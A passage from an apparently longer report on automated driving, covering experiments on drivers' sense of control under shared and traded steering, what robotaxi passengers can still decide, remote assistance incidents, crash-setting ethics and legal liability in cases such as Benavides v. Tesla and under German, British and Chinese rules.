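| Highest steering torque | 0.57 lower |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 longer |
| Conflict, with driver and system pushing in opposite directions | No detectable difference |
| Smoothness, steering reversals and distance from the system's path | No detectable difference |

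The results in the first two rows are the least reliable, though they look the most impressive, because the researchers defined reactions and takeovers differently in the two modes. Under traded control, drivers had to push hard enough to switch the system off. Under shared control, driver and system only had to start pushing against each other, so a driver who simply held the wheel firmly might have seemed to react as soon as the system pulled. The researchers measured torque and time to collision the same way in both modes, so those results are better evidence that shared control helped, though the evidence from time to collision is modest (p = 0.03).

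After each automated run, drivers scored seven statements from 1 to 10. They gave shared control higher scores for having enough control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust. They felt equally responsible in both modes, and equally well understood by the car. The researchers had not predicted any differences in these scores and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they treat the results as ideas for further work.

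Drivers' comments help explain the scores. Some liked always having access to the wheel under shared control, and several found it hard to readjust after abrupt takeovers under traded control. In both modes, drivers felt that the car was taking control away when forces opposed what they wanted to do. One driver felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force certain moves, and another did after disengaging from the wheel under traded control.

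### Slower reactions and more felt control

The researchers also made 15 predictions about how drivers' scores would relate to their behaviour, and confirmed one. The more driver and system pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood. This result holds after a strict correction for 15 tests. But the system followed a recorded path and never adapted to drivers, so it could not understand them, and they felt understood when its path happened to match their own.

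A second relationship was statistically significant in the opposite direction to the prediction. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which people notice more. They also consider whether drivers who felt in control became complacent and reacted late, but doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. That is not a good reason to reject complacency, since their analysis had already accounted for the difference between modes, and complacency could still delay reactions within each mode. The relationship would not remain significant under the strict statistical correction, so it may be due to chance.

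The study was mainly meant to try out a method, and its sample is better suited to that than to judging shared control. All the drivers came from the university's student and research community. The automation was deliberately simple, with no takeover requests or warning sounds. Abbink, an advocate of shared control, was one of the researchers. His involvement doesn't invalidate the results, but an independent group should repeat the comparison with better versions of both systems.

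### Feeling in control without being in control

People's sense of control sometimes follows their actual control, as it did in the flight task, but the Delft experiment may be an exception. Under traded control, drivers could take over the steering completely by applying 0.2 Nm of torque. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is about the force needed to hold up 100 grams. Under shared control, the system kept pulling against them, yet they felt more in control. They may have been responding to a real difference, because under traded control the system soon resumed steering.

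Across these experiments, people seem to feel in control mainly when the outcome matches their intention. How much they contributed matters less, unless they contributed almost nothing. This supports Abbink's view that driver and system can steer together without the driver feeling displaced. It also means that feeling in control is the least reliable sign of actual control when the assistance works best.

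A design could therefore increase drivers' sense of agency without giving them more control, as Ueda's 33% assistance did. A carmaker might do this by accident if it adjusted its steering until test drivers said it felt natural. The illusion would do little harm in a system that never needs the driver, but it could be dangerous at Level 2, because drivers who credit themselves with the car's quick braking may follow too closely or overestimate their ability to handle a failure.

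Wen, Kuroki and Asama, however, think a sense of agency keeps drivers engaged, since people pay more attention to things they control. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify creating the feeling artificially. Wen and Yun's group cites a simulator experiment on emergency braking in which drivers stayed most engaged, and avoided every collision, when the system missed half the hazards. Many drivers with more sensitive systems crashed when they had to respond to a hazard the system had missed. The drivers who stayed engaged may have done so because they really had to respond to hazards themselves, whether or not they felt in control. Giving drivers some real work might keep them alert without making the brakes unreliable.

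A better test of actual control is to change what the driver does and see whether the car behaves differently. In the braking experiment, the car would have slowed whether or not the driver braked. Most people would welcome that in an emergency, but the drivers' ratings could not have revealed it.

### No measurements in Level 3 or driverless cars

No published study appears to have measured the sense of agency in a real Level 3 car or a robotaxi. The closest is the 2018 simulator study, which included automated driving as well as steering help. The flight and joystick experiments suggest that people whose car does all the driving would feel little control over its movements.

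Researchers in those experiments asked only about movements. The blind Waymo rider who spoke of "actually having the control" was choosing his trip and his music, and his answers to a questionnaire about steering would show almost no agency. Researchers would need separate questions about the trip, the manoeuvres and the handling of the car. Time estimates might measure agency over single commands, such as a passenger's request to pull over, if the car responded quickly. Dewey and Knoblich cite reports of binding over delays of up to four seconds.

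At Level 3, the most useful finding would be how quickly drivers regain their sense of agency after taking over from the system. If they feel fully in control after five seconds, well before their steering has settled, they may try to pass another car too soon.

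## What a passenger in a fully automated car still decides

The blind rider who felt in control of his Waymo was choosing the trip, the music and the temperature. Passengers in today's robotaxis decide where to go and when to stop, but the company decides which places and roads it will serve, which route the car takes and roughly where people get in and out. Passengers therefore control only part of the strategic level of driving, though supporters of full automation often assume that this level stays with the person while the car does the rest.

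### One trip from booking to exit

Suppose a woman in Phoenix books a Waymo to visit a friend across the city. She can choose any destination inside Waymo's service area, but not whether the car takes freeways. According to Waymo's *Freeway routes*, the company offered freeway trips in Phoenix and three other areas in May 2026, but only to some riders, while others could join an interest list. In November, Waymo stopped using freeways after California's ban. If a 20-kilometre trip averages 90 km/h by freeway and 40 km/h on city streets, it now takes her 30 minutes instead of 13.

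The software also proposes where she gets in and out, favouring spots the car can reach easily. Waymo lets her pick another spot or move the pin on a map, but she may still have to walk. The car waits for up to five minutes, and she may have to pay a fee if she misses it.

Waymo plans the route and shows it on a map. The passenger can preview it before booking, but the only obvious way to change it is to add a stop. The car may change the route on the way, for example to avoid a busy junction or because it missed a turn. The fare depends on the most direct route, so a detour may take longer but doesn't raise the fare. In 2024 Waymo charged a small fee for each added stop. If the passenger got out for a while, the car drove off and might serve other people until she called it back, so she couldn't leave her bags in it.

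Once inside, the passenger taps a button to start the ride. She may adjust the seat, windows, temperature and music, but all other controls are off-limits, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. During the ride, she can move the drop-off point or end the trip early by tapping "Pull over". The car then looks for a safe place to stop, and staff may call to check that she is all right.

Talking to the car adds little to what a passenger can decide. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduced a voice assistant, based on Google's Gemini, for the company's new vehicle. The assistant can cool the cabin, recommend a coffee shop and pass on a request to pull over. It cannot otherwise affect the car's movement or route, and it has no access to live driving data.

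A robotaxi passenger therefore has less say than someone in an ordinary taxi, who can ask the driver to take the bridge, but more than someone on a bus. The technology doesn't require this, since a Level 4 car could follow any route the passenger picked within its operational design domain. She lost strategic choices to the company and the regulator because of how the service works, and a different service could give some of them back.

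### Letting the car choose the roads

Fossa took up automated route planning in 2024. A driver with a navigation app can ignore its advice at any junction. An automated car carries out the route as well as calculating it, so the passenger has much less chance to choose otherwise. To judge what this does to personal autonomy, Fossa used three conditions from the philosopher John Danaher:

- Rationality: people can choose suitable means to their ends.
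- Optionality: they have an adequate range of options.
- Independence: they are free from coercion and manipulation.

Automated planning usually helps with the first two. Software that tracks traffic jams and closed streets is better than most people at finding the quickest route. It also lets passengers reach unfamiliar places, such as a hospital in another town, without worrying about a wrong turn.

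But people also choose roads for reasons other than speed. Some roads have equipment that collects data about the people who use them, and a passenger who would have avoided such a road may never learn that the car took it. Her wish to arrive quickly has then overridden her wish for privacy without her having compared the two.

Advertising threatens independence more directly. Shops could pay a robotaxi company to drive likely customers past their doors. There is no evidence that any operator does this, but passengers would find it hard to notice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company provided over 400,000 rides a week early that year. One extra minute per ride would take more than 6,600 hours of passengers' time every week, though hardly anyone would complain about a minute. Danaher calls small intrusions like this "algorithmic micro-domination".

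One remedy is a settings menu in which passengers rule out advertising, monitored roads or anything else they dislike. Fossa thinks this would help but doubts it would be enough, because preferences change with circumstances. A woman may not want the car to drive through a neighbourhood she considers unsafe, except when she is late for an important meeting or needs to reach a hospital. Another passenger may not mind driving past shops, except on the day after a shopping trip. If they were driving, they could act on what mattered at the time, but no menu can list every exception in advance.

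This is a good objection to settings that people choose once and forget, but a weaker one to asking passengers at the time of each trip. A booking app could offer two or three routes with the differences marked, as navigation apps do, and accept a change during the ride. Passengers would still not know everything about each road, but the woman on her way to hospital would not have to remember a setting she chose months earlier.

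Fossa also points out that other people have an interest in the route. A central system that spread automated cars across the road network could reduce congestion and energy use, but it would work less well if every passenger insisted on a favourite road. It would also need to know where everyone was going, which creates risks of surveillance and hacking. A city might reasonably keep through traffic out of a residential street whatever passengers prefer, but that does not entitle a company to choose a route for its own profit without telling passengers why.

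### Remote assistance and remote driving

When something blocks the street, the car may find a way round or send a request to the company's staff. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice from elsewhere, while a remote driver performs the dynamic driving task. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the remote assistants at Aurora, a driverless lorry company, to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Aurora's assistants cannot steer, brake or accelerate the lorries.

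Interiano was answering Edward Markey, a US senator who questioned seven companies in February 2026. Waymo told Markey that a car sends a question to an agent when a situation is ambiguous. The agent answers or suggests a path, usually within seconds, and then returns to a common pool to help another car. The software still controls the car and can reject the advice. In one example, it waited for a cyclist to pass before following a suggested path. In most cases, the software resolves the question before the agent replies. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, so they could not have supervised every car continuously.

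Tesla gives its remote staff more power. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, they can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its path and alter its destination or waypoints. As a last resort they can drive it, taking over only at 2 mph or less and never exceeding 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla did not say whether a passenger has to agree to a new destination. The power to change destinations may exist mainly to help riders who ask, but it means somebody else can change even the most basic strategic choice.

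Electrek (2026) counts three crashes of Tesla robotaxis while a remote operator was driving. One car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, and another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both had a safety monitor on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Crash reports leave out interventions that went well, so they can't show how often remote driving fails, although Electrek finds it telling that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision. Calculating the failure rate would require the total number of interventions, which none of the seven companies would disclose, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

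The same report includes connection delays among its concerns, since some research suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter to someone steering remotely, but much less to someone taking several seconds to answer a question while the software drives.

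Wrong answers are a more serious problem. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. These are preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

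All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that this safeguard is weak when the software asks about something it is uncertain of, as it did with the bus, because it has little to check the answer against. It can check a suggested path for cyclists, because it can detect them. A passenger in the back seat might have seen the bus's flashing lights, but could only have asked the car to pull over.

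Slow responses from a company's control room can also cause trouble. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but some sent staff a request for confirmation first. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that a backlog of these requests delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company treats each one separately. How long passengers' trips take then depends on how well the company has staffed its control rooms.

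### Asking for a different way of driving

Passengers could influence some tactical decisions without touching the controls, as drivers supervising automated systems already do. In late 2025, Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, gained a wider range of driving profiles, from the slow, cautious "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often. Li Auto introduced a system in China that year that accepts spoken requests, such as to speed up or slow down. BMW's drivers can request a lane change by looking in the mirror. But all these systems rely on the driver to correct a bad manoeuvre, so a driverless car could not simply copy them.

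Waymo offers no such choice. The company told Markey that its software keeps strictly to posted speed limits, so a passenger who is late cannot make the car go faster. A passenger who feels sick cannot ask for gentler braking either, though that would be easier to justify. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s², and about 64 metres at 1.5 m/s², so gentler braking has to start earlier. This is usually possible at a red light in plain view. If a child runs into the road, the car should brake as hard as it can, whatever the passenger prefers.

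The system must therefore be able to reject requests. Remote assistance already works this way, since the software treats an agent's suggested path as advice and follows it only when the way is clear. Passengers' requests could go through the same checks. They would also avoid the problem that arose with the school bus, because a passenger who says "please overtake" is telling the car what she wants, and the software does not have to rely on her judgement that the next lane is free.

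A sensible system would accept almost every passenger request for more caution but only some requests for more speed. In the earlier example of the lorry doing 80 km/h, the car can nearly always stay behind the lorry safely, but it can pass safely only some of the time.

The car should also explain its refusals. If it says that the next lane is not clear, the passenger knows she can ask again in a minute. Without a reason, she can't tell whether the car refused for safety or because the company wanted to save time. Waymo's voice assistant cannot currently give such explanations because it has no access to live driving data.

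### Owned and hired cars

The owner of a fully automated car would have more strategic control than a robotaxi passenger. The owner could leave belongings in the car, set off without waiting for a booking and have it wait outside a shop. A robotaxi company, by contrast, has to place its cars where the next customers are.

Ownership makes less difference to the choice of driving style than it might seem. A hired car can suit many people because software can load each person's preferences at the start of a trip, as Waymo already does with temperature, legroom and audio. A better reason for the company to offer only one driving style is that it would have to show that each additional style is safe. The maker of a private car would have to do the same.

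An owner would also still depend on the manufacturer. In November, Waymo withdrew its whole fleet from freeways within days. A manufacturer that found a similar fault in private cars could disable freeway driving with a software update, and the owner of a car without a steering wheel could then not use freeways. That might well be the right decision for safety, but the owner would not have the final say over where the car could go.

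### Whether owners should set crash priorities

If a crash is unavoidable and the software can influence who gets hurt, someone has to decide in advance how it should spread the risk. A few philosophers and lawyers want occupants to make that choice, and some ethicists think a manufacturer that makes it for the owner is being paternalistic. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", which the occupant could set to favour the people in the car, to favour others or to treat everyone alike.

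Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued the same year that everyone should have the same compulsory setting, because free choice could leave everyone worse off. As an invented example, suppose each owner's yearly risk of death is 10 in a million when every car is set to cause the least harm overall. Setting your car to protect you first lowers your risk by 2, but if all the other owners do the same, their choices raise it by 4, so you end up with a risk of 12 in a million.

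| Your risk of death, per million per year | Others choose least harm | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| You choose least harm | 10 | 14 |
| You protect yourself | 8 | 12 |

You are safer if you protect yourself, whatever the other owners do. They can all reason the same way, so every owner ends up with a risk of 12 when it could have been 10. A common rule solves the problem because nobody has to fear being the only one to follow it.

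The argument depends on the numbers. If protecting yourself lowered your risk by 5 and the other owners' choices raised it by only 4, everyone would end up slightly safer. The argument is stronger for people outside the cars, because it doesn't depend on this balance. Pedestrians and cyclists have no such setting to adjust, and an owner who shifts risk onto them makes a decision about their lives without their consent. Santoni de Sio and Fossa's suggestion that a parliament or government may be a better judge fits this case well. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles already forbids software that weighs one life against another by personal characteristics such as age.

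The reply is weaker when the owner wants the car to protect others first. That choice mainly puts the owner at risk, much like a driver's choice to swerve into a wall to avoid a child. But the car may also carry the owner's children or a friend who never agreed to the setting, so even this choice should probably apply only when the owner is alone.

Crashes in which software can choose a victim are very rare, and many critics find them too abstract to be useful. The same principle matters more in everyday driving. The cabin temperature affects only the occupants, and taking the scenic road affects mostly them, but how close the car passes to a cyclist also affects the cyclist. Occupants can reasonably choose their own comfort and pace within limits the public has set, but they have no better claim than a manufacturer to set those limits. On this view, a profile like "Mad Max" is hard to defend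 unless every speed and gap it uses is already acceptable to the people around the car.

Police officers and construction crews also make public decisions about the road, and they may override the usual rules at a moment's notice. Driverless cars still have difficulty with this. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because they mishandled closed freeway lanes and junctions where someone was directing traffic by hand. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A human driver would judge from the uniform, the other cars and the rest of the scene. A robotaxi passenger may see all of this too, but the software or a remote agent has to decide.

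## Who is responsible when control is divided

When a partly automated car crashes, people tend to mostly blame the person in the driver's seat, even for failures that hardly anyone could have prevented. Some countries are starting to reduce the driver's responsibility at Level 3, and passengers in driverless cars are now responsible for very little. At Level 2, the driver is still responsible for nearly everything, although in 2025 a Florida jury also held the carmaker liable for a crash.

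### The control principle

Most people accept that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control. In the 1970s the philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out that ordinary judgements often break this principle. If two drivers look down at their phones for the same three seconds and only one hits a child, that driver faces far more blame, although both had the same control over what they did. The principle is therefore open to dispute, but few people would defend blaming someone who had no control at all.

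A driver needs more than a working brake pedal to have control in this sense. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, define a driver's ability as having the competence, skill and opportunity to act, including enough time. People can also be responsible for losing control, as drunk drivers are. The principle applies to blame and punishment more than to compensation. A car's owner may have to pay an injured cyclist without having done anything wrong, because the owner chose to put a dangerous machine on the road and can insure against the cost.

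At Levels 0 and 1 the driver is actively driving, so control and responsibility mostly fall to the same person. A Level 2 driver can overrule the system at any moment but may not realise in time that they need to, as the crashes on Volvo's test track showed. A Level 3 user is allowed to read until the takeover request, then has seconds to resume driving. In a driverless car, the passenger has no control over the manoeuvres. Engineers and managers have some control, but they exercised most of it as a group, months before the trip.

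### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the whole system fails, despite having had only limited control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, and can happen by accident or by design.

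One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters and designers had left out the display the operators needed.

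Elish applies the idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was put on probation. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, so the driver was the last safeguard, but she had been looking at her phone. The case fits Elish's pattern, but that doesn't show the driver was innocent, because the concept describes where blame tends to collect and not how much of it is undeserved.

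News coverage may add to the problem. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found that reports listed distracted driving as a factor in 28.7% of crashes involving such vehicles, compared with 9.8% of other crashes. Automation may make drivers less attentive, or reporters may look harder for a distracted driver when a car is partly automated, but the reports alone aren't enough to tell which.

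### How people assign blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; final version 2020) tested how people divide blame between driver and car. Participants read short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. One party, human or machine, was driving, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. In some stories, the first party drove correctly until the second wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the first failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both were at fault.

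When only one party made a mistake, participants blamed a human (53 points out of 100 on average) and a machine (50) about equally. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human about 13 to 17 points more than the machine. A fully automated car that made the fatal mistake alone received 76 points of blame, a score that combined ratings of the car and its maker. The score for the same mistake fell to 60 if a human supervisor had also missed the pedestrian.

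Participants considered human and machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference. But it disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

Beckers and colleagues tested whether people blame drivers less when they are less able to prevent a crash. Each of 250 participants was given one of five stories. In every story, a car that had been driving itself successfully for a long time met an unfamiliar situation and prompted the driver to take over at once, but the driver failed to do so and the car crashed. The stories differed in what the driver had been doing beforehand: paying attention, using the entertainment system for a few seconds or a few minutes, or daydreaming for a shorter or longer time.

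Participants rated distracted drivers 31 points lower than attentive ones for awareness of the situation, and linked lower awareness to less ability to take control. Yet they blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more, whether the drivers had chosen to read the news or their minds had wandered. In the researchers' statistical model, participants blamed the car about 65 points less than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. The results don't rule out a small effect of ability on blame, but a driver rated 30 points less able would have received at most about 7 points less blame.

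Blaming distracted drivers more can be consistent with the control principle, since someone who chooses to read the news has chosen to be less able to respond. That doesn't explain the heavy blame for drivers who were daydreaming or paying full attention. A better defence is that the researchers asked about responsibility in a broad sense, including legal, causal and moral responsibility and the duties of a role, so some participants may have meant only that taking over was the driver's job. Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people shifted the blame to the car or its maker when the driver had no way to override the system. This suggests that people do care about control, but think a driver has enough of it if the steering wheel is within reach.

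Awad and colleagues expected juries to share this bias. If juries did, lawsuits would put too little pressure on carmakers to fix their systems, and national safety rules would be needed to make them do so.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The first federal jury to decide a case about a fatal Autopilot crash had to divide blame between the driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from work in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone during a call and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car was doing 62 mph (100 km/h) where the limit was 45 mph. It ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

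Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without crossing traffic. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two design faults that the judge allowed the jury to consider. The car let drivers switch Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work, and it did too little to keep them attentive. A driver who ignored its warnings lost Autopilot but could get it back by shifting into park and back into drive. This had happened to McGee 23 times in three months, including once on the fatal journey.

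In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune (2025). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the trial judge declined to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

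Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026. Business groups supporting the company argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented such reckless driving. They say the missing features were not standard at the time, and that automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane might have made cars brake for no reason. They also fear that carmakers will drop useful safety technology if adding some of it makes them liable for not adding more.

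The point about braking is reasonable. The argument is weaker for the other two features, a restriction on where the system works and a camera that watches the driver, because General Motors had offered both in Super Cruise since 2017. It is harder to tell whether these features would have made a difference to McGee, who was pressing the accelerator himself. Autopilot did little to cause the crash if he would have bent down for the phone in any car. But if he did so because he trusted the car to drive, Tesla's design contributed to his inattention, and Tesla could have changed that design.

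The punitive damages may be reduced or overturned. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to apply a state limit of three times the compensation, according to Electrek. The award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, so a limit based on that share would reduce it to about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to any punishment because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, and a company can deserve punishment for its part in a crash that was mostly someone else's fault.

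### Whether dividing the fault is enough

The verdict is some evidence against Awad's prediction, because real jurors who had heard weeks of testimony did not blame only the driver. But McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. He was speeding, on the phone and using Autopilot on the wrong kind of road, so he had far more control over the outcome than the operators at Three Mile Island. A fairer test would be a case in which the driver was watching the road, trusted the car and reacted too late.

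Dividing the fault also helped the plaintiffs in Benavides because they were bystanders. In most fatal Autopilot crashes the driver has died, and Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that most American states give nothing to a claimant who bears most of the fault. If a driver's family lost $10 million and a jury assigned one-third of the fault to Tesla, as it did in Benavides, the family would get $3.3 million in a state that only reduces the award by the driver's share of the fault, but nothing in most states.

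In 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in California, killing the driver. In May 2025, the judge in the resulting lawsuit called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a misrepresentation claim to proceed. Tesla settled before the trial, according to *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company also settled a suit over a fatal crash involving its Full Self-Driving system. Settlements may compensate families well, but they leave open how much a driver's limited ability should count in deciding who is responsible.

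Dividing responsibility into percentages can't settle that question by itself, because it requires a fixed total. A driver may be fully to blame for reading messages while the maker is fully to blame for a design that predictably encourages it. Courts need percentages to divide damages, but to answer Elish's objection, they would also have to ask what an ordinary driver could have done with that system in the time available, and lower the driver's share accordingly.

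Drivers also need evidence of what the car did, and the manufacturer usually holds it. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in the Benavides case, the victims' lawyers had to hire a forensic expert to recover crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having.

### Liability around a takeover request

At Level 3 the driver is allowed to stop watching the road, so the law has to define when the driver's responsibility ends and when it resumes. The table combines driving offences and compensation, which the countries treat separately.

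| Place | While the system drives | After a takeover request | Once the person drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The person is legally the driver but may look away; the owner owes victims compensation even without fault | The person must take over without delay and is at fault for a careless delay | The person |
| Britain, once the rules apply | A company answers for the driving, and the person is immune from driving offences | The immunity normally lasts until the time allowed runs out | The person, unless the system had already made the offence unavoidable |
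| United States | Depends on the state | No settled national rule | The person, though a maker may share the fault |
| China (Shenzhen's rules) | The driver pays compensation and may reclaim it from the maker if the car was defective | The same | The driver |

Suppose a Level 3 car issues a takeover request and hits a stationary van four seconds later, while the person in the driver's seat is still putting down a newspaper.

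Germany's Road Traffic Act, as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, treats anyone who switches on such a system as the driver, even while the car steers itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must take over without delay when the system asks. A four-second delay is probably not careless, so the driver could avoid personal liability, while the owner's compulsory insurance would pay the victims.

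Drivers in Germany have a second duty that fits the control principle less well. They must take over without a request if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended. A burst tyre would be obvious to someone reading a newspaper, but faded lane markings would not. The duty is fair only if courts judge obviousness by what a person who was allowed to look away would have noticed.

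Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility more clearly. While an authorised system drives, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from offences arising from the way the car is driven. The immunity continues during the transition period allowed for taking over, so the newspaper reader would have committed no driving offence. A person who takes the wheel just before an unavoidable crash is still immune for what the system caused, as long as they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver would.

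When the transition period ends, the user-in-charge becomes answerable for the driving, even if they have not touched the wheel. However, the car must be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond, so the user stays immune if it fails to do so and an offence results. The user also remains responsible for unpaid tolls and for tampering with the car to make the system work where it should not.

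According to the government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, users must stay awake, sober and in the driving seat. They may watch the car's built-in screen but not use a phone. The government has not yet set a minimum length for the transition period, and an immunity that ended after three seconds would protect hardly anyone. Under the Act, users must also prove that they were in charge but not driving, and that the transition period had not ended, so they will depend on the car's records.

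British drivers don't have this protection yet. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The law firm CMS expects full implementation, including the system for authorising cars, in the second half of 2027.

The United States has no national rule on who is liable around a takeover request. Florida's traffic laws generally treat an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator. This rule would help a Level 3 user, but it didn't help McGee, who was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. No American court appears to have decided a case about a missed Level 3 takeover.

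Some Chinese cities have their own rules. Under regulations that Shenzhen adopted in 2022, if an automated car with a driver on board is at fault, the driver compensates the victims and can then claim against the manufacturer for a defect. Victims know whom to sue, but a driver who was reading a newspaper while the system drove would have to pay first and then prove that the car was to blame. Of these approaches, Shenzhen's comes closest to making the driver bear the financial burden of the system's failures. China's new safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 sets technical requirements but does not solve this problem.

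### Who answers for a driverless car

A robotaxi passenger who is reading when the car hits someone has no duty to watch the road and no way to steer. Blaming the passenger would break the control principle, but participants in Awad's study still assigned some blame to the occupants of fully automated cars. The law mostly holds companies responsible. In Britain, one company must answer for how an authorised vehicle drives, and a licensed operator must oversee journeys without a user-in-charge. Anyone who uses a driverless vehicle outside this system commits an offence, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone. Passengers have a defence if they could not reasonably have known that the vehicle was being used outside the system.

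Traffic tickets have been harder to adapt to driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance, which goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles and carries no automatic fine. Texas instead treats the owner of the driving system as the operator when enforcing traffic law. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a car with no driver compensates crash victims.

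These rules make clear which company must pay or respond, but they don't identify a person who deserves blame. Hundreds of engineers may have written the software, and a manager approved it, without any of them making a serious mistake. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggest that users of such cars could share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, since they all help create the risk. This works for compensation because it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. But if the money always came from a common fund, companies would have less reason to make their cars safer, so injured people or insurers should still be able to claim against a careless manufacturer.

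Remote staff could replace drivers as the people blamed for failures they had little control over. In Austin, a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. The agent was the person closest to the mistake, but the company had designed the question, chosen what the agent saw and let the software rely on the answer. Britain's planned rules would make the licensed operator, usually a company, responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on a journey. Germany requires each driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre remotely. The car's owner must insure the supervisor against compensation claims, but the supervisor could still face criminal charges. A supervisor with only a few seconds to act and a poor camera view would be in much the same position as a Level 3 driver.

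Regulators can also act against a company without finding anyone guilty. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving applied to the whole driverless fleet and did not require proof that a particular engineer or agent was to blame. A company that can lose its permission to drive has a strong reason to fix its system, whereas blaming an agent would leave the same software on the road.
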